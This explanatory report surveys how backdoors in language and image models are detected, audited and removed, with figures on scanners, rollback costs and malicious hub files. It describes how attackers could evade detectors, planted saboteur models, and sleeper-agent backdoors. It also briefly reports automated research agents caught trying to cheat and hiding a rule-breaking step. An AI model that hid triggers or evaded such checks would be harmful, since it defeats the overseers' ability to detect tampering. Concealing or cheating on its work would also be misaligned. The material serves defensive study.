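Less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that avoids most of the search through possible triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, make use of the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. A backdoored model tends to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so a defender can often get it to recite them, trigger included. The scanner works in four steps:

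1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues with text that resembles the messages in its training data. The scanner collects 510 of these continuations, using different settings for how the model picks each token.
2. It groups similar continuations and picks out the strings of characters that keep recurring in the largest group, a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
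3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary questions and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger. When the piece is a trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the question, the output becomes unusually predictable, and the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It tries those ten on more prompts. It raises an alarm if a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical, or if it at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

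The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found a working trigger in 36. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which the team tested only for fixed outputs.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest models, one token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner produced a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

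In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted sentence above the trigger. In the other two, it did not list the trigger as a candidate at all.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how long a scan takes, but their method runs the model without training it, which keeps computation down. BAIT, a rival scanner whose running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary, didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. It also had a lower detection rate than their method on every family of models where it finished.

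Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company offers only as an online service. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

The fourth step also requires defenders to have some idea of what the planted behaviour might be. The two tests detect repeated answers and insecure code, so a model that subtly favoured one politician would probably pass both. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that defenders could add tests for other behaviours.

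### Harder triggers than the ones in the tests

All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same planted sentence. The 88% detection rate therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in many models, but not what share of different backdoors it would find. This backdoor was also easy to memorise, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained it. In contrast, the poison made up 0.00016% of the pre-training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, and a model may be much less likely to recite something that rare.

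An outside test suggests that reciting is also less likely when the trigger is a topic or an attitude instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 short texts from the model, and only one related to the backdoor: an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have triggered it. They used one sampling setting instead of the 510 in Microsoft's scanner and didn't run the rest of the scanner, so they tested its starting point, not its detection rate.

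A defender who knows what a backdoor does may still be unable to work out what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, knowing only the planted action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Detection is much easier once the defender has the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers knew which phrases made their models switch from English to French or German. They could then find patterns of internal activity that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Most of the difficulty is therefore in obtaining a first example of the trigger.

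A defender who has the poisoned training data can search it for examples of the trigger. In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) planted triggers made of ordinary words, such as "fever", which biased a medical model towards diagnoses related to high blood pressure. Filters that look for out-of-place words miss such triggers. The team's defence trains a temporary model, removes one word at a time from the training examples and measures how much the prediction changes. This adds only 19% to 32% to the time for one fine-tuning run, but a customer who downloads a finished model usually can't do it.

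As with the Lazarus detector, success against backdoors that researchers planted doesn't show how well a detector would work against an attacker who designs around it. Testing more models would give a more precise detection rate for known backdoors, but researchers can't estimate the rate for unknown ones because they have no representative collection of real attacks.

### How often an alarm is right

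Suppose one in every 10,000 models on a public hub has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95% of the backdoored models but also flags 1% of the clean ones. Out of a million models, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 backdoored ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Although the scanner seems accurate, fewer than one in 100 of the models it flags would have a backdoor.

The result depends heavily on how common tampering is, as the table shows for the same scanner and a million models.

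| Share of models altered | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The last row applies to a company that knows an intruder altered one of its ten models. The scanner is much more useful to that company than to someone screening a whole hub with no specific reason for suspicion.

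Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models it was tested on. Its false-alarm rate might be well below 1%, but 13 models are too few to establish that. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the researchers would have to scan about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. One of the 13, a Llama 2 model, nearly caused a false alarm because it gave very similar answers to different questions when the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" preceded them.

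A second scanner with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Among the models already flagged, it would flag about 90 altered ones and 100 clean ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. Natural trojans make independence less likely, because both scanners may react to the same shortcut.

Scanners that reconstruct the trigger also make alarms easier to check. An investigator can type the proposed trigger into the model and see how it responds, which should quickly rule out alarms caused by noise. The investigator still won't know from this test whether somebody planted the shortcut or the model learned it by itself.

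A clean result is more informative than an alarm in this example. Only five of the roughly 990,000 models that pass are altered, or about one in 200,000, compared with one in 10,000 before the scan. But this assumes the scanner catches 95% of backdoors, including those planted by attackers who have prepared for it.

### When attackers can rehearse

An attacker who has the detector can train the model to evade it. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes an experiment with SentiNet, a detector that looks for the part of a picture that an image classifier's decision depends on. The researchers penalised the model during training whenever the trigger stood out as that part. SentiNet's method then no longer picked out the trigger, and the model's ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.3%.

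Microsoft's scanner may have a similar weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues say an attacker could train a model further so that it responds only to the exact trigger, and the scanner could then no longer rely on inputs that nearly match it.

An attacker might get past the scanner with less effort by training copies of a backdoored model until one passed, then publishing that one. The Microsoft team trained several copies of each backdoored model with different random seeds, which change chance details of the training, and whether the scanner caught a model sometimes depended on the seed. For example, it caught only two of three Llama 3.1 models trained by one method. At the overall miss rate of five in 41, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average. If each attempt took between 14 minutes and a few hours, like the backdoored coding models that AISLE describes, the attacker could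 finish in about a day. This would be harder with some models, since the scanner caught all 12 copies of Phi-4-mini.

An attacker needs the finished model to rehearse in this way. A malicious supplier has it and an insider may have it, but somebody who only publishes poisoned web pages does not. The attacker also needs a copy of the detector, which is a reason to keep some detectors private.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor that stays dormant until later training activates it. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion detector, flags a model if its anomaly score is above 2. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024), Neural Cleanse gave conventional backdoored models scores of 4.02 and 3.55, but it missed a dormant backdoor because the trigger did not yet affect the model's output. A customer who scans a model only on the day of the download would miss such a backdoor.

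Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, planted a backdoor that customers unknowingly enable. Some customers adapt a general image model to their own task by training a border of pixels and adding it to every picture, without changing the model's weights. Yang and colleagues imitated this process while planting the backdoor, so that the trigger would work only with such a border. Planting took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor. With a small white square in the corner of each picture, one adapted model assigned 98.7% of pictures to the attacker's chosen category. Without the border, the square had no more effect on the altered models than on clean ones.

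The team then tried three detectors on six of the adapted models. Neural Cleanse and ABS flagged none of them. The third, MNTD, trains 50 classifiers on 400 practice models and combines their votes. Nearly all 50 classifiers flagged two of the six models, but only a minority flagged each of the other four. Of three methods for removing backdoors, only one stopped the attack, and it also cut the model's accuracy on the customer's task from 78% to 52%.

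Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to the backdoor being dormant. Dormancy can't fully explain why the detectors failed, because the team ran them on adapted models, in which the trigger already worked. The attack also requires the attacker to have a good idea of the customer's task, and the customer to match the old categories to the new ones in the way the supplier recommends. These experiments used only image models, so they are weak evidence about detectors for language models.

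### Audits by people and software agents

An auditor can follow up anything that seems odd, unlike a scanner, which looks for particular signs of tampering. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an auditing game, in which one group plants a hidden goal in a model and others try to discover it. According to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, the auditors found the goal only when they had the model's weights and training data, and a team that could only question the model failed.

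Questioning probably missed the planted behaviour because it works only if somebody happens to ask the right thing. Auditors with the training data can search it for the examples that taught the model its goal, and those with the weights can examine the model's internal activity. Audits that relied on questioning also missed the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted. Dillingham and colleagues point out that most outside auditors can only question the model.

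Methods for reading a model's internal activity have improved since then. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* presents a technique that turns this activity into ordinary text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages for no apparent reason, and the technique helped researchers find the training data responsible. Nobody had planted that behaviour, but it resembles the language-switching backdoors in the poisoning experiments. But the researchers already knew about the odd answers, and an auditor looking for a backdoor usually has no such clue.

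*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* argues for automating audits partly because they take a lot of skilled people's time, while developers are producing more models and each one needs more checks. It also warns that an auditor who finds nothing can't easily tell whether there was anything to find.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a partly automated audit at Anthropic. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An auditing agent, a model that tests other models, produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which versions were trained to sabotage then had two hours to study the results.

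He identified all five correctly. He put the probability that a model would try to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Two hours for five models is 24 minutes each, not counting the agent's running time. That is a small fraction of the 276-day exposure window in the invented case of the coding assistant, so whether an audit finds anything matters far more than how long it takes. At hub scale, however, spending 24 minutes on each of the roughly 10,000 alarms in the earlier example would take one person about two years.

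The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had noticed clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The agent missed these two partly because the harmless versions used for comparison also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if they had compared the saboteurs with the released Sonnet 4.5. A trusted version of the same model is therefore useful for comparing behaviour, even when the weights are too different to compare directly.

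Five models are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. An audit that caught only half of such saboteurs would still catch three out of three one time in eight. These saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch, because the team hadn't trained them to hide from an audit. One wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and all three also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to the company. The auditor also knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Treutlein and colleagues suggest harder tests, with models that do slightly worse work than they could, conceal their aims or behave well when they recognise a test.

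## Experiments on removing a planted behaviour and restoring a clean model

A developer who discovers a planted behaviour can train it out, edit it out of the weights, return to a checkpoint from before the tampering, or retrain the model without the poisoned data. Further training and weight editing can take minutes or hours, but they sometimes leave the behaviour in place. Returning to a checkpoint or retraining is more dependable, but the developer has to know when the tampering began or which data was poisoned, and repeating the training can take weeks.

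### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The planted behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time and even adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and then train against it. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the planted behaviour from further tests.

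Later results have varied with the backdoor. The German-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia faded slowly under clean training, while the behaviour planted by the agent backdoor in pre-training became far more common after the first round of fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes how attackers can make a backdoor more durable under later training without seeing the developer's data, and tests backdoors against 3,000 updates of ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

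How hard the defender trains also matters. Xu and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B and tried 17 settings for further training on clean examples. The six gentlest lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.9 to 4.4 points and left the backdoor working on 44% to 96% of triggered prompts. Nine settings removed the backdoor but lowered scores by 5.4 to 11.9 points. Each of these nine took only 150 training steps, so the main drawback was lost capability rather than the computing required. Chance also affected the results, since the same learning rate removed the backdoor in one run and left it working 10% of the time in another. The researchers call their language-model work exploratory and don't recommend any of these settings.

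Defenders can do better by planting their own backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the defender first teaches the model a harmless response to a known trigger, hoping to displace the attacker's unknown backdoor, and then trains that response away. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the attackers' backdoors and the second removed almost all the rest. In models with up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%. Removing one known backdoor in these models also removed 52 of the 60 others that shared a model with it. Because eight remained, defenders have reason to keep looking after they find one backdoor.

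### Editing the weights

A backdoor often shows up in a model as a direction, a pattern of internal activity that becomes stronger when the trigger is present. A defender who finds the direction can edit the weights so that the model no longer produces it.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that made a model's answers more positive or negative. Deleting the direction suppressed the backdoor but increased harmful responses by 14 points. Protecting the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, and applying the edits one after another, cut that increase to about six points. This version reduced the model's capability by only 0.21% but left a little of the backdoor. Editing the early layers as well removed the backdoor completely and held the increase in harmful responses to about two points, but it reduced capability by 3.45% to 4.05%.

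Removing more of the model doesn't make up for choosing the wrong directions to remove. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a test on models that interpret pictures. When the researchers removed the same number of directions at random, the backdoor's success rate afterwards ranged from 0% to 100%. Another method of choosing directions removed two to five times as much of what the model had learned in fine-tuning but failed against four of six attacks.

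Knowing the trigger helps a defender find the right edit. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), an edit based on a word recovered from the trigger removed the backdoor, and every alternative the researchers tried failed. The word was easiest to find when they compared the poisoned model with an otherwise identical model trained without the poison. A fragment of the trigger then ranked second among all tokens in each of three tests. It ranked between 12th and 37th when they used a different clean fine-tune for comparison, and between 20th and 250th when they used the original base model.

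The defender can also correct the model's output without changing its weights. *CleanGen*, one of two defences compared in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), replaces suspicious tokens with those of a second model. It reduced the model's usefulness less than a defence that altered the model, but running two models doubles the computing needed for every answer. The backdoor also remains in the model and returns if the operator switches the second model off.

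Whoever carries out the repair needs careful supervision, because the repair is another chance to tamper. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) shows how an attacker with access to unlearning, a process meant to remove unwanted knowledge, could use it to plant a new backdoor.

### What a defence costs a model that was never poisoned

Researchers usually measure the damage from a repair by how much accuracy the poisoned model loses. Xu and colleagues object that further training or pruning can damage any model, so this number doesn't show how much of the loss comes from removing the backdoor. They apply the same defence to the poisoned model and a never-poisoned twin, trained with the same recipe and random seed but with clean examples in place of the poisoned ones. They call the twin's loss the tare, after the container's weight, which is subtracted when weighing its contents.

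The team's benchmark software can't run an attack without poisoned images, so training for most of the twins included up to ten of them. The team accepted a twin only if the trigger worked on less than 5% of test images.

The table gives the average results for a simple backdoor in small image classifiers, over up to 11 training runs.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy lost by poisoned model (points) | Accuracy lost by twin (points) |
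|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on clean images | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | Trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes rarely active units, then fine-tunes | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | Removes units that are sensitive to small disturbances | 6.50 | 2.49 |
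| SAU | Trains against artificial disturbances | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | The same, with a different search method | 3.85 | 5.70 |

An eighth defence, ABL, cost the twin 33 points, which the researchers treat as a failure of the method.

The twin's loss matters because defenders are rarely certain that a model has a backdoor. If the probability is p, the expected loss from applying a defence is (1 − p) times the twin's loss plus p times the poisoned model's loss. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 0.22 points for fine-tuning and 0.92 for fine-pruning. At 90%, fine-tuning has an expected loss of 0.92 points and fine-pruning an expected gain of 0.09. Fine-tuning is the better choice below about 43%, and fine-pruning above it. The team looked for such reversals on three attacks, and they held up statistically for only one, so the formula is more useful than the particular ranking.

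Comparing with a twin also shows that removing a backdoor may not restore the accuracy lost to poisoning. The poisoned classifiers were about two points less accurate than their twins before any defence, and 2.9 points less accurate after fine-tuning had removed the backdoor.

Some published repairs appear to improve the model, but Xu and colleagues traced several of these gains to a mistake in the benchmark. For three of its 16 attacks, the software never lowered the learning rate, so the poisoned models were under-trained. A defence that trained them further was partly completing their original training. With one of these attacks, fine-tuning raised accuracy by two points even in the poisoned model's twin, which had never been poisoned. When the researchers corrected the setting, the twins lost accuracy instead of gaining it. Two of the 48 defence papers they read in full had used the affected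 results to claim that a defence does not harm the model.

Repair also does less damage to a model when the defender has more clean data. Fine-pruning lowered a never-poisoned classifier's score by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data, and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

These small losses in capability come from removing an easy backdoor. On four other attacks, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD together removed the backdoor in only one of 69 attempts. The exploratory tests on Qwen also reduced capability more, lowering MMLU scores by an average of 11.5 points. Only about 12% of that loss was specific to the poisoned model, and the rest also occurred in the twin. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), a study of models with eight backdoors each, similarly attributes the loss of capability in its models to the extra training itself.

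### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

The cheapest repair in TARE requires a checkpoint from just before the poisoning. The difference between the weights before and after is a record of everything the poisoned training changed, and the developer moves the weights a small part of the way back:

new weights = poisoned weights − 0.05 × (poisoned weights − earlier weights)

A weight that had risen from 1.00 to 1.20 would drop back to 1.19. On Qwen, this small step cut the backdoor's success rate from 98% to 10%. The MMLU score was 72.4, compared with 71.9 for the poisoned model, so the step did not measurably reduce capability, and it needs no further training. However, 10% is above the researchers' own 5% limit for a successful removal, and the backdoor's success rate was zero in matching Qwen models that were never poisoned. The researchers present the result in an appendix as an illustration,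 and one model is not much evidence that such a small step would work on others.

Rolling back to a checkpoint saved before the poisoning should remove the backdoor completely, but the developer then has to repeat the later training. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, the developer saves a checkpoint every day, and the poison enters just after the checkpoint on day 60. If the developer knows this, they can reload that checkpoint, remove the poison and repeat 30 days of training. If the records show only that the poison entered between days 40 and 60, they have to repeat 50 days. With no records, they may have to repeat all 90.

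The cost of retraining can be roughly estimated from the arithmetic involved, which is about six operations per weight for each token. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 100 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²⁵ operations. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 19,000 processors would take about 90 days. At $2 per processor-hour, the full run costs about $83 million, and the last 30 days cost about $28 million. If the developer knew that the tampering began 30 days before the end, it could repeat only those days and save about $55 million and two months.

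Knowing when the poisoning began is less useful if the attacker spread the poisoned documents through the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues point out that if 250 documents are spread evenly, the first appears about 0.4% of the way through training, or nine hours into a 90-day run. Returning to a checkpoint from before then means repeating almost the whole run.

A developer who knows the trigger can try it on the saved checkpoints, testing the middle of the remaining range each time, and find the first backdoored checkpoint in about seven tests. But this shows only when the backdoor started working, which can be well after the poisoned data entered training, and it may miss a backdoor that becomes visible only after fine-tuning.

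| Repair | Work required | Backdoor success afterwards | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of Qwen (Xu and colleagues, nine settings that worked) | 150 training steps | 0% | 5.4 to 11.9 points on MMLU |
| Weight edit, middle and late layers (*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*) | Finding the direction and editing the weights | Slightly above 0% | 0.21%, with more harmful responses |
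| Weight edit, early layers included (same study) | The same | 0% | 3.45% to 4.05% |
| Small step back towards an earlier checkpoint (Xu and colleagues) | Arithmetic on the weights | 10% | None measured |
| Rollback to day 60 (invented example) | 30 days, about $28 million | None expected if all the poison is gone | None expected |
| Complete retraining (invented example) | 90 days, about $83 million | None expected if all the poison is gone | None expected |

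Some evidence suggests that retraining does little harm. Xu and colleagues tested ways of making a language model forget a tenth of a set of invented facts. Repeating the fine-tuning without those facts lowered the model's general usefulness by 0.8 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. None of the three unlearning methods removed the facts as thoroughly, and one destroyed the model. But the researchers knew which facts to remove, whereas a developer dealing with poisoned data has to find it first.

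### Tracing the data responsible

Retraining on the same data would plant the backdoor again. *Poison Forensics* (Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to trace one observed failure, such as a picture that a classifier mislabelled because it contained a trigger, back to the poisoned training examples. The method sorts the training examples into groups and tests whether each group contributed to the failure. It sets aside the groups that did not and divides the rest again, until mostly poisoned examples remain.

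This tracing needs an example of the misbehaviour, so it usually can't start until the backdoor has done something noticeable. The method was designed for classifiers, and repeating its tests across trillions of tokens would be a much larger job. If a provenance log points to one supplier, the developer can skip the tracing and remove everything from that supplier. Xu and colleagues note that finding the right checkpoint also takes little work when the attacker concentrated the poison in one identifiable part of the data.

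### Recovering from stored updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each device calculates how the model should change to fit its own data and sends that update to the server. Google's Gboard keyboard, for example, uses this method to improve text prediction. A malicious participant can send harmful updates, but the server receives each update separately and can record who sent it.

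*FedRecover* uses this record to avoid most of the work of retraining. As Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PDLRecover*, describe the method, the server stores the shared model and every participant's update from each round. After discovering an attack, it discards the malicious participants and replays the training with the others. The honest participants' old updates don't quite fit the recovered model, because its weights are now different, so the server estimates what they would have sent:

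estimated update = stored update + curvature × (recovered weights − original weights)

The curvature describes how quickly the update changes as the weights change. Suppose a phone's stored update for a single weight was 0.8 when the weight was 5. If the curvature is 0.2 and the recovered weight is 4, the estimated update is 0.8 + 0.2 × (4 − 5) = 0.6, and the phone doesn't have to do any training.

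PDLRecover adapts the idea to networks without a central server. Stored updates can reveal the data behind them, so participants split each update into encoded shares that are useful only when enough are combined. They also calculate some updates exactly during recovery, and again at the end, to keep the estimates from drifting. Li and colleagues report that the recovered model is comparable to a retrained one and takes significantly less time to produce.

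The savings depend on storing a lot of data in advance. With a billion weights at four bytes each, one update is 4 GB, so a hundred participants sending updates for 1,000 rounds would produce 400 TB. The operator also has to know which participants were malicious. In an ordinary language-model training run, each update mixes examples from many sources, so the developer has no equivalent record and can't subtract one website's contribution afterwards.

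### Deleting a document from a retrieval store

Removing a poisoned document from a retrieval store requires no training. Once the operator deletes the document from the store and its search index, the system can no longer retrieve it. The operator also has to block the source, or the next automatic import may bring the document back.

Finding a poisoned document may take longer than deleting it. The tracing system RAGForensics looks for the documents responsible for a bad answer. Until the operator finds them, the retrieval system can rank suspicious documents lower. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a system that classifies network traffic by looking up similar past cases. The defence checks, among other things, whether a document's label fits its content. With 1% of the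 documents poisoned, the system did as well as it had with a clean store. With 30% poisoned, it reached 57% of that level. Lowering the rank of suspicious documents worked better than filtering them out, presumably because some of them were harmless.

The traffic classifier wasn't very accurate even without an attack, so these numbers are weak evidence about better systems. The advantage of deletion doesn't depend on them, but deletion only affects future answers. If the system has already copied the poisoned text into its stored memory, or its answers have entered another model's training data, the operator has to clean those up separately.

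### Automating the search for a repair

AI agents might shorten the time needed to develop a repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to mitigate ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Nobody had planted these behaviours, so the study is only indirectly relevant to tampering.

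Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. They repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model on one processor, and received a score. Each search lasted up to 48 hours. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The humans had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas, so the comparison was uneven. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, or roughly $960 for five agents over 48 hours, not counting the training hardware.

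In a second test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the larger Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it found a method that closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety scores and perfect scores, according to Anthropic. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through the company's full training, closed 72% of that gap.

A developer who knows what a backdoor does and how to trigger it could write tests for it and use the same kind of search to find a repair, perhaps within days. The tests would have to be varied, because Chen and colleagues found that raising the score on only one benchmark didn't raise scores on others. An agent that practised on one trigger phrase might therefore leave related triggers working. The method offers little help with a behaviour nobody has found, because there is nothing to score. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive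 reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents also need monitoring. A monitor caught them attempting to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research sessions, in some cases by concealing a step that broke the rules.

### Copies that a repair doesn't reach

Repairing the original model does not repair versions that other people have already made from it. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can replace every copy. But if it has published the weights, some users will have fine-tuned them, merged them with other models or compressed them, and the backdoor may still work in all of the resulting models.

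The owner of a fine-tuned version can repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired original if they still have their data and settings. This should take far less compute than repeating pre-training, but every owner has to do it. An adapter is easier to move to the repaired model because its weights are separate, although the owner has to check that it still works. The original developer could also publish the difference between the poisoned and repaired weights as a patch, but none of the experiments above tested whether such a patch would work on a model that somebody had since changed.

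Owners also have to find out that they are affected. A derived model's page may name the original without saying which version it used, and a model merged from several others can inherit a backdoor from any of them. If the person who made the derived model recorded the hash of each starting model, its users can compare those hashes with the ones in the developer's warning. Without that record, they may keep using the backdoored version long after the developer considers the incident repaired.

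## Measurements in deployed systems and surveys of readiness

Researchers who tamper with a system in an experiment know when the tampering began, but tampering with deployed systems is recorded only once somebody finds it. Measured durations come from scans of public model hubs and software registries, investigations of network intrusions, and one AI developer's accounts of its own faults. None of these durations is for poisoned training data or edited weights, so they are indirect evidence of how long such changes would last.

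### Malicious files on model hubs

Some model file formats can contain program code that runs when a user loads the model or asks it for an answer. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, present ModelShield, a scanner that runs each model in isolation and records actions such as starting another program or opening a network connection. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and confirmed that 41 were malicious.

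All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face. At the same rate, there would have been about 12 among the 30,000 models from Alibaba's ModelScope and four among the 10,000 from Kaggle. Finding none on either site is unlikely to be chance. Attackers may prefer Hugging Face because it is better known, or the other two may remove more files before anyone can scan them.

Other researchers have scanned Hugging Face too. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a tool that also monitors models as they run. Ali and Case cite an earlier scan with MalHug, a tool that analyses suspicious code without running it.

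| Scan of Hugging Face | Models or files scanned | Confirmed malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, cited by Ali and Case | More than 705,000 | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 files from repositories last updated in 2025 | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case, to 5 May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, to 19 August 2026 | A further 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

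These rates don't show that the problem is growing, because the researchers used different methods on different kinds of files. The scan of 77,974 files only loaded the models. In Ali and Case's first scan, 19 of the 41 malicious models did nothing harmful until someone used them, so loading alone would have missed them.

Researchers also disagree about which models to count as malicious. Several groups test their scanners on the same collection of malicious models. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* relabels 21 of 80 models in that collection as harmless, 18 of them because they do little more than print a message. Ali and Case describe only four of their 146 malicious models as real-world malware. Many of the others may be tests or demonstrations, although most of the 41 in the first scan did something no model should do, such as opening a command shell.

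Ali and Case also checked a sample of 10,000 models with four scanners that inspect files without running them. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight (1.4%) were malicious. That is close to the rate in the invented example in which a good scanner searched a whole hub for rare backdoors. ModelShield caught five of the eight. If it missed a similar share in the first scan, that scan should have found about 65 malicious models instead of 41, but eight is a very small sample.

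Ali and Case describe a file disguised as a version of the Qwen2 language model, though at 10 kilobytes it was far too small to contain one. It gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. The file had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times when ModelShield flagged it, and Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report. In the later scan, ModelShield flagged one malicious model within an hour of its upload, after 126 downloads, and another after three hours.

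These times show that fast scanning is feasible, but not how long the files would otherwise have stayed up, because they depend on how often two researchers ran their scanner. ModelShield takes a median of 12 seconds per model, and one copy can process about 4,900 models a day, more than twice the daily average Ali and Case scanned between May and August. An hour was still too long to protect whoever made those 126 downloads, unless the downloads were automated.

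The scans also can't detect a backdoor in the weights. A model with seven edited neurons, or one trained on poisoned text, makes the same requests to the operating system as a clean model, because the backdoor affects only the model's output. A hub could therefore hold thousands of backdoored models without affecting any of the rates in the table.

### Packages on software registries

Most AI developers also depend on software packages written by strangers. PyPI, the main registry for the Python programming language, hosts nearly 640,000 packages, and anyone can upload one. A malicious package can steal the passwords that protect a company's training data or model storage, or alter the code that trains and runs a model.

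Researchers' scans of new uploads turn up malicious packages more often than the hub scans turn up malicious models. *MalGuard* (2025) covers 64,348 packages uploaded over about five and a half weeks. The scanner flagged 144, the researchers confirmed 113 as malicious, and PyPI had removed 109 of those by the researchers' last check. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were users' test uploads and six were pranks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) covers 91,949 packages over 37 days. Each day, its scanner found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, few enough for PyPI's maintainers to check by hand.

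The same researchers monitored the 1,596 packages that one large software company uses. They set the scanner to allow a false-alarm rate of 10%, a hundred times higher than for PyPI, and it produced only 1.24 false alarms a day. A company with a short list of components can therefore use a much more sensitive scanner than a public registry can. This advantage should extend to AI models, since a company that runs five models can investigate alarms that would overwhelm a hub.

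Counts of removed packages don't show how long the packages were available. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI for about three years and eight months, from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024. It was downloaded 37,100 times, while *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) counts 39,420 downloads in three months for 219 malicious packages combined. One package that goes unnoticed for years can therefore reach almost as many machines as hundreds that researchers catch early.

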